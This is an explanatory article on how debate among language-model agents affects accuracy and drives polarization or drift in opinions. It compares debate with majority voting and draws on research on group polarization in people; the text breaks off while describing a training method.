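# Polarization and drift toward extreme positions when language models argue with each other

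## What can happen to opinions when language models argue?

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again, over one or more rounds. Researchers proposed it to get more accurate answers, and have since used it to grade other models' work and, in a looser form, to simulate how opinions spread through a population. Debate can correct mistakes or spread them. On moral and political questions, where nobody has an answer key, it can move a whole group to a position that few of its members took at the start.

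A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. An agent is one running copy of such a model, with its own prompt (the instructions and text it receives) and its own conversation history. Five agents may use five models from different companies, or all use the same model.

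Copies of one model can disagree even when given identical prompts, usually because of random sampling. At a temperature above zero, the program does not always choose the most probable token, so two copies may begin a sentence differently and end at different answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which formalizes debate among identical agents, treats this randomness as the only difference between them. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this variation, but in practice some remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it mainly to server load. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one is chosen. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*,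 Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 198 hard science questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, three times each in identical calls. Pairs of answers to the same question disagreed 22% of the time.

### One debate, step by step

Later experiments commonly follow the form of debate that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, restate it as a sequence of rounds. For example, three agents might have to work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes.

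1. Each agent answers alone and gives its reasoning. Two of them reach 16:25. The third turns 95 minutes into an hour and 55 minutes and reaches 16:45.
2. The software running the debate copies the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's conversation.
3. Each agent answers again, with the question, its own earlier answer and the others' answers in front of it. The third agent may now locate its faulty conversion and switch to 16:25. It may also switch merely because two others gave a different time, and the record of answers would look exactly the same.
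4. After a fixed number of such rounds, the software counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

Designers vary nearly every part of a debate. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, describes a debate as a graph in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second can see the first one's output. To settle on an answer, most systems take a majority vote, let a judge decide, or continue until no agent disagrees, usually with a cap on the number of rounds. Tillmann makes the fair complaint that papers do not always distinguish a majority from a consensus. Three agents out of five are enough for a majority, but a consensus requires all or nearly all of them to hold the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

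A second group of experiments records how opinions change, rather than seeking a single answer. Each agent plays a persona, a description of a person. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave each of ten agents a name, age, occupation, political leaning and starting opinion. At each of 100 steps, the software picked two agents at random. One wrote a short social-media post, the other read it and reported a reaction, and a separate model converted that reaction into a number from -2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for).

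In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, with every agent hearing every statement. After each round, each agent rated its agreement with six statements from 1 to 7. Three favoured subsidies and three opposed them, so an agent that agreed with everything would score at the midpoint rather than appear to support subsidies.

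In a debate, disagreement comes from sampling or from differences between models, whereas in a persona simulation the experimenter writes it into the prompts. An agent that changes sides in a simulation has therefore also departed from its assigned character. A large change of opinion may be due as much to the model's failure to stay in character as to the persuasiveness of the arguments.

### Four outcomes on one scale

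Suppose five agents start at 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 on the scale from -2 to +2. We can describe the group by its mean and its spread. The mean is the sum of the positions divided by five, which is 1.0. The spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. The differences here are -1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the average square is 0.4 and the spread is 0.63.

| Outcome | Final positions | Mean (change) | Spread (change) |
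|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 (0) | 0 (-0.63) |
| Splitting into camps | -2, -2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.4 (-0.6) | 1.96 (+1.33) |
| Group polarization | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 (+0.8) | 0.40 (-0.23) |
| Directional drift | -1, -1, -1, -1, 0 | -0.8 (-1.8) | 0.40 (-0.23) |

By polarization, most people mean splitting into camps, where agents leave the middle of the scale and gather toward opposite ends. In psychology, group polarization means that discussion moves a group's opinions further in the direction the group already favoured. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) takes this definition from Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiments with people. The group in the table leaned toward +2 before discussion, then leaned further and disagreed less afterwards. Directional drift is movement toward one side whatever the group's starting lean, usually toward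 a leaning built into the model.

The labels can overlap. Five agents that all finish at 2 have reached consensus and have also polarized as a group. A bigger problem is that drift can look like group polarization. If the model's built-in leaning had been toward +2, drift alone could have produced the third row of the table. To distinguish the two, an experiment also needs a mirror-image group that starts at 0, -1, -1, -1 and -2. Group polarization should push that group's mean below -1, while drift toward +2 should raise it.

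The summary numbers also don't show whether agents have split into camps, so one has to look at the positions themselves. Agents at -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2 have a spread of 1.41, and agents at -1, -1, 2, 2 and 2 have a spread of 1.47, but only the second group has an empty middle. The ends of the scale also limit movement, since an agent that starts at the top cannot go higher. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* chose starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 because they left the most room for movement in either direction.

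### What counts as an opinion

A program's opinion can only mean something researchers measure in its output, and they measure different things. The simplest measure is the option the agent chooses. It is easy to compare between rounds but coarse, because on a yes-or-no question it doesn't change until the agent switches answers. Some experiments also ask the agent to rate how much it agrees with the message it has just read. Others ask how confident it is. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) collects a confidence score from 1 to 10 and treats it as a self-report, not a calibrated probability, so answers scored 9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

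Answer probabilities are the probabilities that the model itself calculates for each option. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) sent the model a separate request with the reasoning step switched off, asked for a single letter standing for one of the options, and read the probability the model gave each letter. This method can detect changes even when the chosen answer stays the same, since an option may fall from 95% to 60% and still be chosen. However, the conditions differ slightly from those in the debate, where the agent reasons before answering, and many commercial services do not return the probabilities.

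These measures can disagree even when none of them is faulty. In one of Qian's debates, two models both rejected the claim that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. One attacked two of the other's reasons but still labelled its reply "strongly agree", since it shared the conclusion. That label rated agreement with the partner's message, not with the survey question. The other model conceded both points and rewrote its statement but kept its original option, so its text showed a change of position that its chosen option did not. Over whole debates in that experiment, the chosen option stayed the same in more than 90% of comparisons, although reported agreement varied widely with the tone of the instructions. Anyone claiming that "the models came to agree" needs to specify whether the text, the chosen option or the agreement label changed.

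### Would the answer have changed anyway?

When an agent answers B, reads three peers who chose C, and then answers C, the peers may have persuaded it, or it may have changed its answer because it was asked the same question again. A reflection control separates these two effects. The same agents reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers, so their peers cannot have caused any changes they make. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) builds this control into a short conversation. The agent's earlier estimate appears in the history as its own statement, and the last message either reports a peer's estimate or only asks the agent to reconsider.

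Language models can change many of their answers even without seeing what their peers think. Hao and colleagues took multiple-choice exam questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and had each copy answer again. The copies changed 37% of their answers with no peer information, 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. The last figure is less than 14 percentage points above the control, so discussion can't be credited with all of those changes. Peers did still influence the answers. In 29% of the cases where a copy kept its answer in the control, it switched to a peer's answer when it saw only the peers' choices. Because the copy saw no reasons, this is conformity in the plain sense of changing an answer because others hold a different one.

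The control has to closely match the experiment, including the model and the wording of the prompt, because both affect how often answers change. On the same kind of exam question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 48%, when it could see its peers' answers. On the science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider.

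Models can come to agree by reconsidering their answers alone, much as they do after a debate. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether code was correct. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a point. In a matched comparison, having the models reconsider without any peers produced 79.6% of the increase in unanimity. Shu had to exclude cases in which any model's reply was unreadable. These were disproportionately the contested cases, so the figures describe the easier ones.

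The same happens with opinions that have no right answer. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues started mildly committed personas with a spread of 0.47 on a scale from -1 to +1. For agents running on Claude Opus 5, the spread fell to 0.16 after 20 rounds of discussion and to 0.14 without any discussion, so they didn't need discussion to converge. For GPT-4.1, the spread fell to 0.34 with discussion but rose to 0.60 without it, so comparing only the start and end of the discussion understates its effect. The control without discussion also removes the step in which agents write statements, so some of the difference may come from writing statements rather than from receiving those of other agents.

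When a group must give one answer, debate can also be compared with a majority vote, which takes the most common of several independent answers without any discussion. This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 68% of the time. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that when agents answer independently and the right answer is even slightly more likely than any other, the chance of a correct vote approaches certainty as the group grows. Copies of one model tend to share their errors, so real groups gain less. But a debate starts from the same independent answers, so any gain that comes merely from having several answers should be credited to the vote rather than the discussion.

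Hao and colleagues tested enough conditions to separate the effect of discussion from the effects of voting and reconsidering. Across 4,900 exam questions, a single copy of GPT-4o scored 75.1%. A vote among five copies scored 76.2%, and a vote after each copy had reconsidered alone scored 77.4%. A vote after the copies had exchanged full answers and reasons also scored 77.4%, but used 57% more text than reconsidering alone. Comparing the debate only with the single copy would have made discussion appear to add more than two points. The experiment tested one round of debate among copies of one older model, and a mixed group might do better.

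Researchers can't calculate those accuracy figures for value questions, which are moral or political questions with no agreed answer. They can still take a vote before the discussion to record where the group started, and use a reflection control to see how its members' opinions would have changed without discussion. With both, they can work out how far discussion moved the group and in which direction, but not whether the group was right to move.

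## When should a discussion make its members more certain?

A group can be right to finish a discussion more certain than any of its members were at the start. Suppose three engineers each examine different evidence on whether a bridge is safe. Each began by thinking both answers equally likely, and each now puts the probability that it is safe at 70%. If their evidence is independent, they should put that probability at about 93% after sharing what they found. Independent here means that, once we know whether the bridge is safe, one engineer's findings don't help predict another's.

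The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Each engineer went from odds of 1 to odds of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who had all three pieces would reach odds of (7/3)³, about 12.7, which is a probability of 12.7/13.7, or 93%.

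If the engineers had all read the same inspection report, the factor would apply only once, and they should stay at 70% however long they talked. Most real groups have a mix of shared and private evidence. Suppose a shared report justifies 60% by itself (odds of 1.5), and private evidence then takes each engineer to 70%. Each engineer's private evidence multiplies the odds by 14/9, and pooling all of it brings the group to 85%. Confidence can rise even when one member disagrees. From even starting odds, independent views of 70%, 70% and 40% pool to 78%, which is higher than any member's own estimate.

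This arithmetic supports more confidence in a claim, but usually not a more extreme claim. Three people with good independent reasons to think a tax should rise by 1% have grounds to be surer of 1%, not to demand 3%. A more extreme position can be justified when members have each given weight to the same starting point. Suppose three members start at 0 on an opinion scale, and each finds independent evidence pointing to 2 and settles on 1, giving the starting point and the evidence equal weight. When they combine their evidence, it should have three times the weight of the starting point, so the group should move to 1.5, further than any member had gone alone. Scales that run from "strongly against" to "strongly for" mix confidence with extremity, so it is often unclear which of the two has grown.

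### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooling the same evidence justifies only one increase in confidence, however many rounds the discussion lasts. Suppose the engineers, all now at 93%, meet again, and each treats the others' 93% as new evidence. They multiply three odds of 12.7 to 1 and arrive at 99.95%, although nobody has inspected anything since the first meeting.

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. This failure, which the paper calls persuasion bias, gives well-connected people more influence than the accuracy of their information justifies. *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) tested the model on groups of four. Each member received a private estimate of an unknown number,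 and all the estimates were equally reliable. In each of sixteen rounds, members sent their current estimates to some of the others.

In the model, each member simply averages the estimates in view, including their own, every round. That would be reasonable once. Over many rounds, the group keeps recounting the information of anyone who has many listeners, or whose listeners are themselves influential. One of the networks in the experiment worked like this:

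| Member | Hears | Has as listeners | Predicted weight in the final consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 38% |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 3 | 7% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 19% |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 36% |

The four private estimates should each get a weight of 25%. If member 1 starts at 100 and the others start at 60, they should settle on 70, but repeated averaging takes them to about 75. Members 3 and 4 have two listeners each, but member 4 has almost twice member 3's weight because one of member 4's listeners is member 1, whom everybody hears.

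The participants had a diagram of the network and earned more for accurate estimates, but they still moved toward the unequal weights and came close to them with practice. In a ring, where each person exchanged estimates with two neighbours, they moved toward equal weights, as the model also predicts. An earlier experiment by Corazzini and colleagues on a different network had suggested that the members who listen to the most people have the most influence. Brandts and colleagues repeated that experiment and again got results consistent with persuasion bias.

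An average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the model can explain why a group gives one member's information too much weight, but not why the group moves beyond everyone's starting position. That happens only if members treat repetition as added support, as the engineers did at their second meeting. When every agent in a debate reads every other agent, each gets equal weight, as in the ring, but equal weights do not protect the group if all the agents start from the same evidence.

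People double-count information even when they know exactly how it came to be repeated. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate a number from the readings of four computers. In one task, some participants saw the readings themselves, which were 12, 9, 10 and 0 and average 7.75. Others saw the 12, followed by its average with each of the remaining readings: 10.5, 11 and 6. They could have recovered the original readings with simple arithmetic. Averaging the four messages directly gives 9.88, because the 12 contributes to every one of them.

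Most participants corrected for the repetition either fully or hardly at all. The error almost disappeared when there were only two messages, and the vast majority avoided it when they worked with both versions of the problem, so their difficulty was in noticing the overlap, not in doing the arithmetic. The true number in that task was 10, so the faulty method happened to land closer to the truth, which is why a single good result is little evidence that a group combined its evidence properly.

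### What shared errors do to a vote

Voting depends on independence too. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the theorem that, on yes-or-no questions, the majority of a large group is almost always right if the voters are independent and each does better than chance. If three such voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

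Now suppose the voters tend to make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between any two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The effective number of voters, meaning how many fully independent voters would carry as much evidence as the n actual ones, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three voters with a correlation of r = 0.9 count as 3/2.8, or about 1.07, independent voters. Adding more barely helps, because the result can't exceed 1/r, or about 1.11. The formula gives the number of independent measurements whose average would be as precise as the average of n correlated ones. It is exact for averages but only a guide for majority votes.

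A simple model shows how copying affects accuracy. Suppose that 90% of the time all three voters follow one shared hunch, which is right 60% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently, each with the same 60% accuracy. The correlation between voters is 0.9, and the majority is right 60.5% of the time. With unlimited voters it would still be right only 64% of the time, slightly less often than with three independent voters. Unanimity also loses most of its value as evidence. Three independent voters are right 77% of the time when they all agree, which happens 28% of the time, while the copying voters all agree 93% of the time and are right in only 60.5% of those cases.

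Voters can agree often without r being high. Two independent voters who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about nine in ten yes-or-no questions because both are usually right. Estimating r requires checking whether one voter is more likely to be wrong when the other is, which researchers have done for both people and debating language models.

### How human groups move

*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes an experiment by James Stoner, then a master's student at MIT, in which all but one of the groups shifted toward risk after discussion. The conventional view before 1961 had been that groups compromise and so avoid risk. Stoner gave male graduate students of industrial management twelve dilemmas. In one, a person with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to choose the lowest probability of the company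 proving financially sound that would justify the move. They answered alone, discussed each dilemma until they reached a unanimous decision, and then answered alone again, knowing they could differ from the group. Of the final private answers, 39% had moved toward risk, 16% had moved toward caution, and 45% had not changed.

Groups showed this "risky shift" on some dilemmas but became more cautious on others, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Researchers noticed that groups moved in the direction they already leaned, and moved further when the lean was stronger.

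Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) applied the same design to political attitudes instead of risk. French students rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans alone, agreed on ratings as a group, and then rated them alone again. Their favourable view of de Gaulle and their unfavourable view of Americans both became stronger. According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, they concluded that polarization is likely when a topic involves the participants personally. This may be why earlier experiments on judging the length of lines found conformity instead.

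Sunstein's law of group polarization generalizes these results. It states that deliberation usually produces group polarization, both in the group's decision and in its members' own opinions. But a group can move the other way if the defenders of the majority view argue badly, or if one member knows the right answer to a factual question.

Human groups can also show directional drift. In a study of about 300 experimental juries, those that initially favoured light punishment gave even lighter ratings after discussion, and those that favoured heavy punishment gave heavier ones, a pattern known as group polarization. When juries in the same study set damages in dollars, however, awards generally rose after discussion, whether they had started low or high. Sunstein, who worked on the study, attributes this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in cases against companies, where it is easier to argue for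 sending a strong signal than for restraint. Most of the law students in a follow-up experiment agreed that higher awards were easier to argue for.

### Arguments or appearances?

Persuasive-arguments theory, one of psychologists' two main explanations for group polarization, starts from the arguments that members already know. Suppose each of three members knows two arguments for a proposal and one against. If the arguments in favour are all different but the argument against is the same, the group has six arguments for and one against, and everyone has a reason to move further in favour. If the arguments in favour are also the same, discussion gives no one a new argument.

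This resembles the engineers' pooling of independent evidence, except that the list contains only the arguments these members brought, and like-minded people tend to bring arguments from one side. Sunstein concludes that people can respond rationally to everything they hear and still end up mistaken.

According to social comparison theory, people adjust their positions to appear the way they want to, both to others and to themselves. Someone who likes to think of themselves as fairly bold may discover that the rest of the group is just as bold, and take a bolder position to keep their relative place. This can move people past the group's average, whereas conformity would only draw them toward it. An early experiment supports the theory. People shifted toward risk after only learning one another's positions, by about half as much as after a discussion. But Sunstein points out that the others'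 positions may also have served as information, so the experiment doesn't establish that social comparison caused the shift.

The theories make opposite predictions about a group split into two opposed camps. Social comparison should widen the gap between them, while an exchange of arguments should narrow it. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments that created such groups from 455 undergraduates. The camps moved strongly toward each other, and the usual polarization effect also appeared but was much smaller. In Sunstein's account of this work, opposed groups of three converged most on obscure facts, such as the US population in 1900, and least on familiar controversies, such as capital punishment. That fits persuasive-arguments theory, since people have probably already heard most of the arguments about capital punishment.

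Sanders and Baron (1977) argued that social comparison motivates people to shift their positions and that arguments only make the shift easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the opposing view that arguments alone can cause the shift. Isenberg's 1986 review statistically combined the results of earlier experiments and found that both processes contribute, but that arguments have larger effects. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* also describes both theories as having held up over time.

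Repetition also seems to contribute to polarization. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Repeatedly stating a view made people's attitudes more extreme, and the effect was greater in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. Restating a view is unlikely to give the speaker new evidence for it.

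### Discussions that did not polarize

The main counter-evidence comes from deliberative polls, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin pioneered. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public, assign people at random to small groups and send everyone balanced briefing materials. The groups hold discussions with a moderator who intervenes little, and they question panels of experts. Participants fill in anonymous questionnaires before and after, and the groups never have to reach a decision.

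In a British poll on crime, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. The law of group polarization predicts the opposite. But other polls strengthened the initial majority, and Sunstein judged much of the early data consistent with polarization.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues later examined 372 small groups from 21 polls in *Deliberative Distortions*, for a total of 2,601 group-issue pairs. They placed opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted a group as polarizing if its mean moved toward the nearer end. That happened in 45.4% of cases, and the average movement was 0.022 away from that end. The spread of opinion narrowed in 59.5% of cases, but by very little on average. Individual participants did change their views, by about a fifth of the scale on average.

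Fishkin is a co-author, but the dataset is large and is strong evidence that discussion doesn't always polarize. It is weaker evidence about what prevented polarization, because all the polls used the same basic format. Luskin and colleagues emphasize that the groups made no collective decision, that organizers discouraged people from announcing their final positions, and that random assignment mixed people with different opinions. Sunstein attributes more of the effect to the briefing materials.

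A lack of polarization is not in itself an improvement either. If three engineers with independent evidence are each 70% sure before a meeting and still 70% sure after it, they have failed to use each other's evidence. Luskin and colleagues would count a change as an improvement if it brought people closer to the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, but nobody can observe those opinions.

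### Telling justified shifts from unjustified ones

One test concerns whether people could have predicted their own change of mind. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* starts from a basic property of rational belief: the average of the beliefs someone expects to hold after receiving new information must equal the belief they hold now. Suppose each engineer's inspection gives the right answer 70% of the time, and one of them has found the bridge safe. Before hearing from the other two, that engineer should expect the following:

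| What the other two found | Probability | Resulting belief that the bridge is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both found it safe | 37% | 93% |
| They disagreed | 42% | 70% |
| Both found it unsafe | 21% | 30% |

The three resulting beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 70%. An engineer who expected the meeting to raise their confidence would have a reason to raise it beforehand. An observer who already knows that all three found the bridge safe can predict the rise to 93%, but only because the observer has more information than any one engineer. Experimenters who sort groups by initial leaning are in the observer's position, so the predictable shifts they find do not by themselves show that people reason badly. The shifts are more suspect when the members already knew what everyone else thought and why.

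Researchers can check calibration on questions with known answers. If groups are 93% confident in a set of claims after discussion, but only 70% of those claims are true, the groups have probably counted shared evidence as if it were independent.

Without an answer key, an experimenter can still change something that should make no difference, such as how often one person repeats an opinion, and see whether other people's opinions move. *Popular opinion not always so popular*, from the University of Michigan, describes experiments with more than 1,000 students in which one person stating an opinion three times was on average 90% as effective at making it seem widespread as three people stating it once each. The effects should have been far apart, because repetition by one person is evidence of only that person's view.

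Group identity may also cause polarization. In an experiment that Sunstein discusses, participants considered issues such as theatre subsidies and nuclear power, some by computer from separate rooms and others together in one office. The experimenters stressed to some participants that their group consisted entirely of first-year psychology students, and treated the rest as individuals. Polarization was greatest among people in separate rooms who were reminded of their shared identity, and least among people in separate rooms who were treated as individuals. Being a psychology student is no evidence about nuclear power, so the extra polarization is hard to justify.

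The wording of the question can serve the same purpose. Sunstein imagines people who lean toward better job opportunities for women but are sceptical of "feminism". A group of them discussing jobs might become committed enough to embrace feminism, while an otherwise identical group discussing feminism might become sceptical enough to begin doubting the case for better opportunities. If the two groups reach incompatible conclusions only because they started from different questions, at least one shift was unjustified, even if nobody can tell which.

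## Does debate beat a simple vote on questions with known answers?

Early experiments suggested that debate made language models more accurate. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported better reasoning and fewer factual errors after models read one another's answers. Other groups soon added judges or gave the models roles.

Self-consistency, a majority vote among several answers sampled from one model, also did well and used less compute than debate. According to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Shu describes later audits of debate as increasingly sceptical, beginning with Smit and colleagues, who found that debate often failed to beat simpler ways of combining answers.

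### Five agents, with and without the debate

*Debate or Vote* measures how much of the improvement comes from having several agents and how much from their discussion. Five copies of a model answered each question and voted, then debated and voted again. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, grade-school math problems (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two texts. The table gives average accuracy. Each kind of debate ran for two rounds.

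| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, each agent reads only some of the others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate, a central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting beat debate on average with both models, although it used only the initial answers. Longer debates did worse, with averages of 70.5% and 67.6% after five rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, voting and debate scored within two points of each other.

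Voting's clear win on average comes in large part from the questions with numerical answers. On Arithmetic and GSM8K, which require a number, the Qwen agents scored 99% and 94% by voting, compared with 76% and 89% after two rounds of debate in which they read everyone's answers. On the other five benchmarks, which are multiple choice, either method may come out a point or so ahead. Qwen averaged 70.3% with the same debate and 69.1% with voting, while Llama averaged 64.7% with debate and 66.1% with voting.

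The way software extracts final answers from agents' free text can determine whether debate or voting scores higher. When *Debate or Vote* used the extraction method of Du and colleagues on GSM8K, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When it told agents to put their final answer in curly brackets, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the early gains from debate may have come from making answers easier for software to extract.

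### Why discussion can leave the average belief unchanged

*Debate or Vote* also offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. To respond, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution set by those counts, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. Averaged over both draws, the chance of giving an answer is its count divided by the total of all the counts. After reading its peers' answers, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each peer that gave it.

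For example, an agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer. It reads one peer answer, which has a 0.6 probability of being right.

- If the peer is right, the counts become 4 and 2, and the belief rises to 4/6, or 0.667.
- If the peer is wrong, the counts become 3 and 3, and the belief falls to 0.5.

The expected belief is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is 0.6 again. In general, suppose an agent's counts total S, its belief in the right answer is p, and it reads m answers that are right with average probability q. Its expected new belief is

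(pS + mq) / (S + m).

The expected belief equals p whenever q equals p. The theorem's symmetry condition requires an agent's belief in the right answer to match the average belief of the agents it reads. When the condition holds in every round, the belief is a martingale, meaning its expected next value is always its present value. Identical agents that all read one another satisfy the condition because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. If the peer in the example were right with probability 0.8, the expected belief would rise to 0.633.

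The engineers who inspected the bridge each had separate evidence, so someone who knew the truth would expect pooling that evidence to move them toward it. Identical copies of a language model have no separate evidence to pool, and in this theoretical model they only combine more samples from the same beliefs.

Even when the average belief doesn't change, beliefs can shift a lot in any one debate, and the final vote can be less accurate than the first. Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and each then adds all five agents' answers, including its own, to its counts. Before the exchange, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. Afterwards, the agents share a new belief between 0.3 and 0.8, which averages 0.6, and a fresh vote is right 66.7% of the time. Accuracy falls because the agents are now more likely to be wrong at the same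 time.

Individual agents' measured accuracy stayed mostly flat from one debate round to the next, as the theorem predicts, but there were exceptions. On formal logic, the average Qwen agent fell from 49.4% after the first exchange to 40.5% after the fifth. On arithmetic, a Qwen agent scored 81.4% alone, while the average agent scored 54.0% after one exchange. Neutral mixing of beliefs can't explain a fall that large, so reading other agents' answers seems to have lowered accuracy on some tasks.

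The theorem also suggests a remedy, making right answers harder to abandon than wrong ones. In one test, the software froze any agent as soon as it gave the right answer. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires the answer key, so the result shows only how much debate could gain. In a practical version, agents copied the current majority 30% of the time. Accuracy after two rounds averaged 76.3% across the benchmarks, slightly below the 76.9% for voting without debate.

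### When one good argument outweighs two votes

The counting model gives a proof and a guess the same weight. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that agents respond to the content of what they read. In its model, a question has several possible interpretations, called latent concepts, one of which is the most likely to produce the right answer. After reading the other responses, an agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each interpretation, based on how probable those responses would be if that interpretation were correct.

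Suppose two agents give a wrong answer with vague reasons, and each of their responses is 1.5 times as probable under the wrong interpretation as under the right one. A third agent gives a careful derivation that is nine times as probable under the right one. A reader who starts at even odds should end at 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, in favour of the right interpretation, and so should side with the minority.

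Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats the initial vote under several conditions. The most important are that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, and that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the right interpretation best. They acknowledge that copying and shared biases can violate independence. If all the agents start with the same misunderstanding, they have no correct response to build on.

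The same arithmetic can also overturn a correct majority. If two agents are right for weak reasons and the third makes a persuasive but mistaken argument, the odds are 4 to 1 against the correct answer. The listed conditions do not seem to exclude this case, so the guarantee is safest where correct arguments tend to be more convincing than mistaken ones.

In the experiments, seven agents debated for up to ten rounds over judgments such as which of two responses was better. Debate did better than the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, worse in six and the same in one. The largest gain was 4.1 points, for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a test of judging responses to instructions, and the largest loss was 7.8 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on a reasoning benchmark. Most differences were small compared with the standard errors, which were usually two to four points. On one benchmark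 that the team examined closely, the agents in most groups were either all correct or all incorrect by the second round. The vote needed only seven answers, while a full debate needed about ten times as many.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems are compatible. *Debate or Vote* describes a neutral situation in which no agent has anything special to contribute, and Hu and colleagues describe one in which some agent does. Yoa and colleagues built a system that is meant to use debate only when it might help. One agent, the leader, answers alone, and the software checks the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its final answer. If the leader seems uncertain, the software brings in one peer at a time, first to challenge the answer and then to help the leader revise it.

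On 500 maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% with this system, 86.4% with a vote among seven answers and 74.8% with ordinary debate. The lead over voting amounts to four questions, but the system used only about 1,100 tokens per question, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for the debate. The confidence check is useful, but it would let confident mistakes through without any discussion. In a pooled sample from two models, answers that looked almost certain were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for answers whose least probable token had a probability below 0.5.

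### Training a model to judge the arguments it reads

If debate helps only when agents can recognize a better argument, one response is to train them to do so. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting model with "private critique". After reading its peers' responses, an agent adds their answers to its counts as before, but it also adds weight based on its own assessment of the arguments.

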